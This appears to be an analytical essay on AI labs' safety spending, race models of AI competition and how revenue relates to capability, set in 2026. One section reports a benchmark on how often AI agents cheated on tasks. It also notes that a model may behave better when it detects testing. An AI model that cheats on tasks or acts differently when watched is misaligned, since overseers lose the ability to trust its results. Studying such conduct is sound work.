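The best-known benchmark comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers published in Science in 2024. They urged AI companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. They thought safety research was lagging badly and cited an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

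One-third of Anthropic's R&D in the first half of 2026 would be about $3.2 billion, nearly seven times the central estimate above. The comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic because Bengio and his co-authors used a broad definition that included making models robust, serving the needs of diverse groups and helping society withstand misuse of AI. But even the high estimate of 10.6% is less than a third of the target.

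The number is a judgement about priorities. Bengio and his co-authors did not calculate that a lab spending 33% would be safe or that one spending 25% would not. Their argument supports a large increase from spending levels at the time, but not a specific amount.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team, Superalignment, "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team, which was to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves.

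OpenAI promised to spend on safety a fifth of the compute it had secured "to date", meaning by mid-2023. Many people remember this as a fifth of all its compute, which would have been much more because its capacity kept growing. OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023. A fifth of that is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 1.9 gigawatts it had two years later. It is unclear from the announcement whether "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the pledge larger.

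The team apparently never got the promised compute. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after creating it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute".

In August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. Unlike the old promise, this one applies to a total that can grow with the company, and "safety efforts" can cover far more than one team's research, perhaps including the cost of filtering customers' requests. OpenAI does not seem to have published any figures that would show whether it has kept the new promise.

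The pledge failed partly because nobody outside OpenAI could tell what it required or whether the company was complying. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a remedy in which each lab would record every job it runs, along with the chip type, hours used, person or system responsible, and purpose. The lab would then convert the chips to a common unit, classify each job and publish the totals. In the paper's illustration, a lab cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers.

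A lab that keeps its own log could cheat, for instance by labelling a capabilities experiment as monitoring. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic scheme would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but estimate that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to confirm a cut from 66% to 20%. But if they mean six percentage points of all compute, it would not be accurate enough to verify a safety share the size of Anthropic's.

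### Should labs have to spend a fixed share?

The main argument for a fixed share is that it protects safety work when a lab is in a hurry. Without a guaranteed budget, a safety team must argue for every large experiment, as Superalignment did, against colleagues whose projects bring in money sooner. A guaranteed share removes most of those arguments and grows with the rest of the lab. If the rule applied to every lab, it would also put each one at less of a disadvantage.

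A fixed spending share would also give labs a reason to relabel existing work as safety. The hypothetical lab described earlier could raise its safety share from 2% to 12% just by counting more of what it already does. Requiring a share of compute instead of money would help, because a log of computing jobs is easier to audit than a budget, but it would still be unclear whether training a model to follow instructions counts as safety.

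Some safety costs are also about the same for every lab, so they take up a larger share of a small lab's budget. A thorough test of whether a model can help with biological weapons might cost $5 million at any lab. That is 5% of the budget for a lab that spends $100 million on R&D, and 0.025% for one that spends $20 billion. One-third could be more than a small developer of translation software needs to spend on safety, but too little for a lab whose models do most of its research.

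The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, prefers a conditional rule. Regulators would specify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Once a lab crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move compute and staff out of that research, either into making AI research safer or into serving customers and building applications. This would tie the response to the danger and spare labs whose models pose little risk. But unlike a fixed share, it depends on tests that detect in time that a lab has crossed a threshold, and on the lab being willing to report the result.

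A small minimum share of R&D compute for safety, with a published definition and outside audits, seems easier to defend than one-third of all resources. Labs could still be required to do more when their models became more dangerous. The minimum would mainly stop safety work from shrinking to almost nothing in a fast-growing lab. Anthropic's 6% suggests that a requirement of a few per cent would be feasible.

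### When researchers, compute or time are scarce

More money doesn't always produce more safety research. The central estimate for Anthropic implies that each member of its safety staff used about $2.6 million of compute in six months, five times the cost of employing them. If the company tripled its safety compute without hiring anyone, each would have $7.8 million to use, and some would run out of good experiments before using it all. AI agents that design and run experiments help staff use more compute, though people still have to decide which results to trust.

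Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so a lab that wants more of them quickly has to hire them from other employers. If Anthropic raised its offer and recruited 20 people from a university or a government institute, its safety spending would rise by perhaps $20 million a year, but the world would have no more safety researchers than before. The move could still help safety if the researchers had better models to study at Anthropic, or harm it if their old employer had been one of the few independent checks on the labs. Spending on training new researchers increases the supply, but takes years to show results.

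When a shortage of compute limits safety work, a cash grant may achieve less than reassigning chips the lab already has, because the lab can't always buy more at short notice. But someone must be willing to delay a product or a training run to free up those chips.

Of the things safety testing requires, time is the hardest to buy. A lab can run many automated tests side by side, so doubling the budget for them may halve the time they take. But some dangers emerge only after people have worked with a model for weeks. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that a tester of OpenAI's GPT-4 had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. Ten times as many testers might have found them sooner, but a lab that releases its model after one week could still miss them. Delaying the release by another seven weeks may lose more in sales than all the tests cost, but safety budgets don't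 include those lost sales.

### Money from outside the labs

Governments and charities spend far less on AI safety than the largest labs appear to. The UK's AI Security Institute, probably the best-funded government body of its kind, had an annual budget of about £66 million (nearly $90 million) in 2025. That year, Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in one call for proposals. If Anthropic's central estimate held for a full year, its spending would be $950 million, over ten times the British institute's budget.

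Compute accounts for most of the gap. Anthropic's safety staff would cost about $150 million a year, less than twice the institute's budget. Outside groups can therefore have almost as many people as a lab's safety team, but far fewer chips. This makes them better suited to testing finished models, studying policy and checking the labs' claims than to trying new training methods on the largest models. Cheap access to a lab's models and spare chips might help them more than a cash grant of the same value.

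Two new sources of money could eventually be much larger. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $325 billion at the company's latest valuation, or less if new investors have diluted it. The foundation pledged $25 billion to health and resilience to AI without saying when it would spend the money or how it would divide it between the two. If a fifth went to resilience over ten years, that would be $500 million a year, over five times the British institute's budget.

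Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval. At a company value of $1.42 trillion, those shares would be worth about $71 billion. Its board may add another 2% of the shares for each 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. After one such rise, the fund could hold 7% of the shares, worth about twice the original amount. Most of this probably won't go to safety work as defined here. Anthropic intends to keep its safety research in the company, and it cites help for workers who lose out from AI as an example of what the fund could support.

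Donations by Anthropic's staff may matter more for independent safety research. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all the company's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that its staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. The charge for matching was $2.0 billion in the third quarter. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, treated an earlier charge as a sign of how much money charities would soon receive and how much it would cost investors. If a tenth of the third-quarter match went to AI safety, that $200 million would be more than twice the British institute's annual spending.

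An analyst should not count Anthropic's matching donations of shares as safety spending until it is known where the money goes, because it could equally go to other causes, such as malaria nets. Even then, the money should be counted only once, either when Anthropic gives the shares or when a charity spends the proceeds. Because the donors' wealth depends on Anthropic's share price, a research group that relied on them might hesitate to publish findings that could hurt the company. Government funding therefore has some value as a check on the labs, even when the amounts are much smaller.

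## Judging whether competition raises or lowers safety spending

No lab has published the share of its spending that goes to safety over several years, so nobody can check directly whether that share fell as competition grew. The debate relies on economic models and a few public decisions by the labs. One side argues that safety work slows a lab down, so close rivals will skimp on it. The other argues that customers, courts and regulators punish unsafe products, so a lab that skimps will lose business.

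### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and precautions slow them down.

1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and some maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
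4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins.

If two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 know neither their own capability nor each other's, and both choose the same safety level, s, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises to about 51%. A win is worth s on average, so the team gains 0.01 × s. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now slightly more likely to fail, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × 0.5. The gain exceeds the loss whenever s is above 0.5, so both teams keep lowering s until it reaches 0.5, where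 the chance of disaster is 50%.

If both teams had chosen complete safety, each would still have won half the time, with an expected payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.25. Neither team can bring about this outcome alone, because the other would gain by cutting its precautions.

With n teams, the same reasoning gives s = μ / (e × n), capped at 1. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from this formula and the ones Armstrong and colleagues derived for better-informed teams.

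| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The chance of disaster rises with the number of teams in every column. It can fall, however, when capability matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. If μ is 8 and e is 1, the chance is 2.1% with two teams and 1.6% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

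The model's most surprising result is that the danger also rises when teams know more about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks than a team that doesn't know where it stands.

When the teams know all the capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by e. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and e is 0.5. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, because the follower could overtake it only by going below 0.3 and would gain nothing by doing so. The follower values the leader's success half as much as its own, so a 30% chance of its own success is worth no more to it than a 60% chance of the leader's. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster doubles from 40% to 80%.

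This lead is in capability, so the revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is weak evidence of how cautious either company can be without falling behind. The model also assumes that all precautions slow a team down, but some, such as Anthropic's newer classifiers for blocking dangerous requests, barely do. The argument applies better to precautions that take time, such as holding back a finished model for another month of tests.

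Later models with more realistic companies mostly give the same result for the effect of adding competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In this model, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well try to win.

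Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the reasons labs race. The paper measures danger on a scale where about 0.7 means an even chance of catastrophe. Three competing labs each accept another month of delay only if it removes at least 0.083 of danger, but under a rule binding all three, removing 0.0025 would be enough. Most of the difference, 0.075, comes from the contest for the commercial prize, and another 0.005 comes from each lab ignoring the danger it creates for the others. However, Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would spend half their compute on capability research, which means its large share of the difference is partly an assumption.

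### When more money buys safety

A lab with more money can buy more safety work and more capability at the same time. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, worked out which effect is larger. Each lab in their model divides its compute between performance and safety:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

odds of avoiding a disaster = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

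A and B are constants. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder a model is to make safe as it becomes more capable, so a high θ means a high "safety tax". If a lab multiplies both kinds of compute by c, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Growth therefore makes the lab safer only if θ is less than α/β.

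Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a lab's odds of avoiding a disaster are 4 to 1, or 80%. The lab then quadruples both kinds of compute. If θ is 0.5, its odds improve to about 5.7 to 1, or 85%. If θ is 2, they fall to 2 to 1, or 67%. In both cases, the lab spends four times as much on safety and its safety share stays the same. The risk of disaster can therefore rise even when a lab increases its safety budget and maintains its safety share.

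Jensen and colleagues also modeled two identical labs that choose how to divide their compute, and found the same dividing line. Cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is below α/β and more likely if it is above. They tested this numerically on many sets of values but did not prove it.

Extra revenue should work much like cheaper compute for a lab whose purchases depend on its cash. But nobody seems to have measured θ for frontier models, and it probably varies with the type of danger. For example, greater capability may make a chatbot easier to keep polite but an agent harder to monitor. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the effect on safety depends instead on the number of firms. Extra resources for each firm always speed up development, but they make it safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many.

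### How customers, courts and regulators reward safety

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they don't compete by abandoning safety tests. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) say the most plausible reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers have made safety failures expensive. The same forces apply to AI labs. A bank whose coding agent deletes customer records will look for a more reliable one, and may sue. A lab that expects this has a reason to spend money on safety even if it cares only about profit.

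Competition can strengthen that reason. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several businesses that build products on one developer's AI, such as travel agencies with chatbots that might give customers bad legal advice. These businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profit, because a safer product takes customers from competitors. But the developer may invest too little, because the businesses keep part of the benefit of its investment. Frontier labs are in the developer's position whenever they sell to other businesses. The model does not include catastrophic risks.

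According to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), competition can lead a firm to release its product prematurely to get ahead of a rival, or to delay release to learn from the rival's mistakes. Premature release becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike.

Askell and colleagues themselves thought incentives for safety were weaker in AI than in most industries. Customers can't easily tell how dangerous a complex model is, and competition gives labs a reason to withhold the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the outside evaluators examine confidential data about how much AI was speeding up its research. It then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main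 conclusions, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

Many of the people at risk are not customers. In 2018, Volkswagen recalled over 8,000 cars because of a possible brake fault, which also endangered pedestrians, who had no say in which car anyone bought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same reason for expecting AI companies to invest too little in preventing harm.

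Lawsuits also give a lab only a limited reason to spend on safety, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a lab worth $1.42 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected cost to society is $100 billion. But the lab can lose at most its own value, so its expected loss is about $14 billion, and that is the most it has a financial reason to spend on prevention. Commercial success narrows this gap, since a more valuable lab has more to lose.

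Even so, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that many AI firms probably see falling behind as a greater threat to their survival than rare, uncertain lawsuits. It proposes compulsory insurance. Insurers don't have to choose between safety and faster research, so they could set minimum precautions for every lab.

Together, these arguments suggest that competition affects different kinds of safety work differently. It probably raises spending on failures that customers notice quickly, such as agents that destroy files. It probably also makes labs less willing to wait for slow tests or pay for research into rare catastrophes. Total safety spending could rise or fall, and even if it rose, labs might still neglect those tests and that research.

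### Whether a successful, safety-minded lab helps

Anthropic's supporters argue that a careful lab at the frontier can show that safety is compatible with commercial success, and that its rivals will copy it. The best evidence for this is the spread of published safety policies. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and comparable documents came from OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Also in May, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish similar policies. Anthropic isn't solely responsible for this, because outside researchers had helped develop the idea and governments were pressing for it. Publishing a policy also requires little spending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little evidence on whether the labs' shared voluntary measures work in the long run.

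Critics reply that Anthropic mainly adds another strong competitor. In Gan's model, going from two labs to three shortens the most dangerous period of AI development from about 28 months to 18 and raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. These figures are illustrative, and they apply to Anthropic only if there would have been one fewer competitor without it. Its researchers and investors might have built up another lab instead.

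More money for a careful lab may improve safety less than one would expect. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising a lab only somewhat more careful than its rival often makes the world less safe, because the rival cuts corners on safety to keep up. A subsidy so large that nobody else could compete would have the opposite effect, since the favoured lab could spend on safety without worrying about rivals. Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI is nowhere near that large.

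Much depends on what rivals do when one lab slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect them to slow down too if the lab's promise to do so is credible. Gan finds that rivals match a small slowdown only if the prize for winning is more than N × (N − 2) times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, where N is the number of labs. This is always true with two labs, but with four the prize must be more than eight times that amount, or the rivals speed up.

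*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some support for copying. In the experiment, pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more, but it raised the risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

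The results did not support the predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 players, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, so the study's title claims more than the evidence supports. Copying an opponent can spread safe choices as well as unsafe ones. The short game also differs from competition between AI labs because players have no investors and can immediately see what their opponent did.

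### What the labs did in 2025 and 2026

Some labs' safety policies depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promised to announce any such change publicly. When Google DeepMind published its framework in February 2025, it warned that its adoption of the measures in it might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. These clauses are good evidence that the labs expected competitive pressure on safety, but they do not show that any lab has used them.

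*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought so, and Amodei agreed. A month later, Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Kaplan told Time magazine that such commitments made little sense while competitors pushed ahead. According to Time, the new policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believe that the company is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. That resembles the two-team model, in which only a team with a lead can be careful without losing the race.

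The decision is among the clearest cases of a lab weakening a safety promise because of its rivals, but it is much weaker evidence about revenue or spending. Anthropic was hardly in commercial trouble, since its sales would triple within weeks, and the promise concerned when to stop, not how much to spend.

Whether the old promise was worth keeping depends on how rivals would have responded. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all labs, which supports Anthropic's reasoning. Fudenberg and Koh's model offers a counterargument. In it, two firms may each want to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, they stop at or before a definite point. If they find out too slowly, or each strongly suspects that the other will never stop, they can continue until a disaster happens. A lab that withdraws a promise to stop may deepen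 that suspicion.

In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it contains no penalties and no limit on speed. He also tested a stronger measure, requiring every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute. In his test, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but the labs respond to the added safety by racing faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute. A rule about safety spending alone would therefore lose some of its benefit.

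On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its organisers also cited the February decision. The accusation of racing fits Anthropic's business plan. The number of signatures is evidence of distrust, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic spends on safety or what it would have done with fewer rivals.

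Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits for labs that same month, with perplexity as the shared measure. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Labs would agree not to go below a certain level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Altman and Brockman extended the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which praises competition for driving progress and preventing concentrated power, but also calls for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Each step up would require new safeguards, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter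 than people AI can get*.

In his reply, Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He also objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Labs usually measure perplexity after a model's initial training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code. Two labs could therefore report the same perplexity of 8, even if one then spent ten times as much as the other on reinforcement learning and ended up with a far more capable model.

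Amodei has also proposed laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's principles, which include outside audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. Such evaluators could help with slow news in Fudenberg and Koh's model if labs let them report what they find.

These proposals may be more than public relations, even though a lab gives up nothing by supporting a limit until it takes effect. Bueno de Mesquita argued in the University of Chicago article that a firm may sincerely want common rules for selfish reasons, because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Leading labs might also like limits that stop others from overtaking them. The proposals are consistent with both motives. They are better evidence that the labs feel competitive pressure than that they have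 already cut safety spending because of it.

### Comparing revenue with how models behave

If revenue pays for safety work, labs that earn more might release better-behaved models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, measured how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Lab | Runs with cheating | Lab's third-quarter revenue |
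|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | $10.0 billion |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | $17.0 billion |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | Unknown |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | Unknown, probably much smaller |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | Unknown |

The four labs rank similarly on revenue and good behaviour, but this could be due to chance. With Google DeepMind third by revenue, the revenue ranking differs from the ranking by the behaviour of each lab's best-scoring model here only in the order of OpenAI and Anthropic. That gives a rank correlation of 0.8, where 1 means identical rankings. But four of the 24 possible orders would match the revenue ranking at least this well, so chance alone would produce such a result one time in six.

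The result also depends on a guess about Gemini's revenue. The correlation falls to 0.2 if Gemini earns more than either Anthropic or OpenAI, which the range of estimates allows. Google's two models are also further apart than OpenAI's is from SpaceXAI's. The same parent company funded both, so something other than revenue must explain most of that gap, perhaps the models' size, age or training.

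Even a stronger correlation wouldn't show which factor causes the other. Good behaviour may raise revenue, if customers pay more for agents that don't cheat. A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. Cheating on tasks is only one kind of bad behaviour, so a low cheating score doesn't mean that a lab spent heavily on preventing catastrophes.

Following each lab for several years, to check whether its models' behaviour changed after its revenue did, would be more informative than testing more models from the same few labs. Adding models would not help much, because the same staff build a lab's models with the same methods.

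### A checklist for claims about revenue pressure

Suppose a critic claims that a lab cut its testing of a new model from eight weeks to three because it was losing sales to a rival. These checks apply to that claim and similar ones.

1. **Find out exactly what changed.** Compare the old policy or schedule with the new one. A shorter test, a smaller budget and a weaker promise are different things, and one can change without the others.
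2. **Put the events in order.** The lab must have felt the pressure before it made the decision. Use the sales figures its managers had at the time, not accounts published months later.
3. **Identify the kind of pressure.** Customers, investors and fear of a rival's next model can all hurry a lab. The teams in the two-team model race without any revenue at all.
4. **Look for evidence from inside.** Memos, budget requests or several independent witnesses are much stronger than timing. The claim that OpenAI starved its Superalignment team of compute is credible largely because several insiders supported it.
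5. **Consider innocent explanations.** Automated tests may have become faster, or another team may have taken over some of the work. If the three-week test covers everything the eight-week test did, the lab has saved time without cutting safety.
6. **Compare similar decisions.** Check how the lab treated earlier models when sales were strong, and what rivals did under the same pressure. If every lab shortened its tests that year, a new testing method may be the reason.
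7. **Ask who benefits from the claim.** A rival, an investor or a departing employee may be right, but so may the lab's denial. Look for a source with less at stake.
8. **Match the conclusion to the evidence.** Timing alone supports "the lab cut testing after its sales fell". To say "because its sales fell", the critic needs evidence of how the decision was made, and needs to rule out the likeliest alternatives.

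## Testing revenue as a measure of capability or influence

Revenue measures what customers pay for a lab's released products. It leaves out free use, models the lab keeps to itself, and whatever a product is worth to customers beyond its price. A programmer who pays $20 a month for Claude and saves five hours of work at $60 an hour saves $300 worth of time, but Anthropic records $20 in revenue.

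### Better models or wider adoption

A lab's revenue can grow because its models can do more, or because more people start using what the models could already do. In You and Bye's terms, the first is progress and the second is diffusion. Progress can keep raising revenue for as long as models improve, while diffusion slows significantly after a few years. They expect revenue would grow for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow, so some of today's sales come from people starting to use what older models could already do.

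OpenAI's early growth probably had both causes. It earned about $28 million in 2022, when GPT-3 was still a niche product. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then raised its annualised revenue to $1 billion in 2023, after which growth slowed to threefold a year. Coding agents set off a similar jump in early 2026. Nobody knows yet whether each new level of capability will start its own wave of adoption or the market as a whole will become saturated.

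One way to separate diffusion from progress is to sort sales by task. Suppose 10 lawyers at a firm each spend $50 a month on AI summaries. A year later, 40 lawyers each spend $200 because a new model can also draft contracts. The firm's monthly bill has risen from $500 to $8,000. If $3,000 of the new bill is for summaries, which the old model could already write, then $2,500 of the increase comes from diffusion. The other $5,000 is for drafting contracts and comes from progress.

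The labs could do this calculation, but they don't publish sales by task. Outsiders can still compare growth in users with growth in revenue. ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and over 1.2 billion by December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. OpenAI's run rate grew about 2.5-fold over roughly the same months, so revenue per weekly user nearly doubled. Paying users rose from about 59 million to over 100 million, if both counts include business users.

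Anthropic's growth also came largely from heavier use by existing customers. Its sales in the first half of 2026 were 14 times what they were a year earlier. If customers from a year before were spending nine times as much, as its retention figure suggests, they accounted for nearly two-thirds of those sales. But a customer may spend more because the model has improved or because more of its staff have learned to use the old one, so neither calculation fully separates progress from diffusion.

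### How the labs rank on four measures

A capability index combines a model's results on many tests into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives more weight to harder and more informative tests. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The research firm Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes another index that gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge.

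The table uses each lab's highest score among the models that the sources cover. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Lab | Revenue run rate | Compute at end of 2025, million H100e | ECI | Artificial Analysis, October 2026 | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $81 billion (October 2026) | 1.19 | 174 (November 2026) | 58 | 245 million a month (May 2026) |
| OpenAI | about $50 billion (November 2026) | 1.74 | 169 (October 2026) | 57 | 1.2 billion a week (December 2026) |
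| Google DeepMind | Not published | 1.58 | 166 (October 2026) | 59 | 1 billion a month (October 2026) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Not published | 1.00 | – | – | 1 billion a month (May 2025) |
| SpaceXAI | under $1 billion (before SpaceX bought xAI) | 0.62 | – | – | 117 million a month (March 2026) |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion (August 2026) | – | – | 32 | – |
| Moonshot AI | $1.0 billion (summer 2026) | – | – | 46 | – |
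| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion to $1.0 billion (summer 2026) | – | – | 32 | – |

The ECI scores come from *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026; Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Most of the user counts come from *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* (The News in Data), and Google's count comes from *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

Anthropic leads on revenue and on the ECI, yet it had less compute than OpenAI or Google DeepMind and has far fewer users than either. OpenAI has the most users and probably had the most compute. Google leads on the Artificial Analysis index. The table therefore doesn't support any single ranking of the labs. Its compute figures are also almost a year older than its capability scores.

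The order at the top of a capability index is also unstable. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first when Artificial Analysis launched the current version of its index on 27 October, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed it by one point a day later. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that in mid-November two Gemini models were effectively tied for first place on Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers, and that Meta's Muse Wonder was slightly ahead of Opus 5.5 there. Arena measures which answers people prefer, so it rewards pleasant writing as well as ability.

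Leads have also been short. GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, but Epoch AI found that no model since has led for much longer than three months. The ranking can therefore change between two quarterly reports. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so Claude Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra in November equalled about four months of progress. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top.

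Scores need dates because they can change even when the model stays the same. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model an ECI of 166, but its score was 169 by late October. For this reason, Raschka (2026), who keeps a public gallery of models, stores the date and version of every Artificial Analysis score.

The scores by subject help explain Anthropic's revenue. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics, with 170, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. In late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues again ranked an OpenAI model first overall but judged it weak at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). Businesses pay much more for help with software than for proofs. Revenue may therefore be a fair guide to which lab is best at the work customers currently buy, but a poor guide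 to general ability.

### Chinese models and the price of a few months

How far the Chinese labs trail depends on the test. Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones on the ECI since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were four months behind closed ones on average in early 2026. But *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

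The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train models on public questions. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private or hidden material, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. The new version also gives more weight to practical work by agents (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*), which may explain some of that growth.

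The revenue gap looks larger than the capability gap when both are measured in months. If Anthropic grew steadily during 2025, it passed Z.ai's August 2026 run rate around April of that year, which puts Z.ai about 16 months behind on revenue. On private tests, open models in general were at most eight to ten months behind. In dollars, Anthropic's run rate at the end of July was over 35 times Z.ai's.

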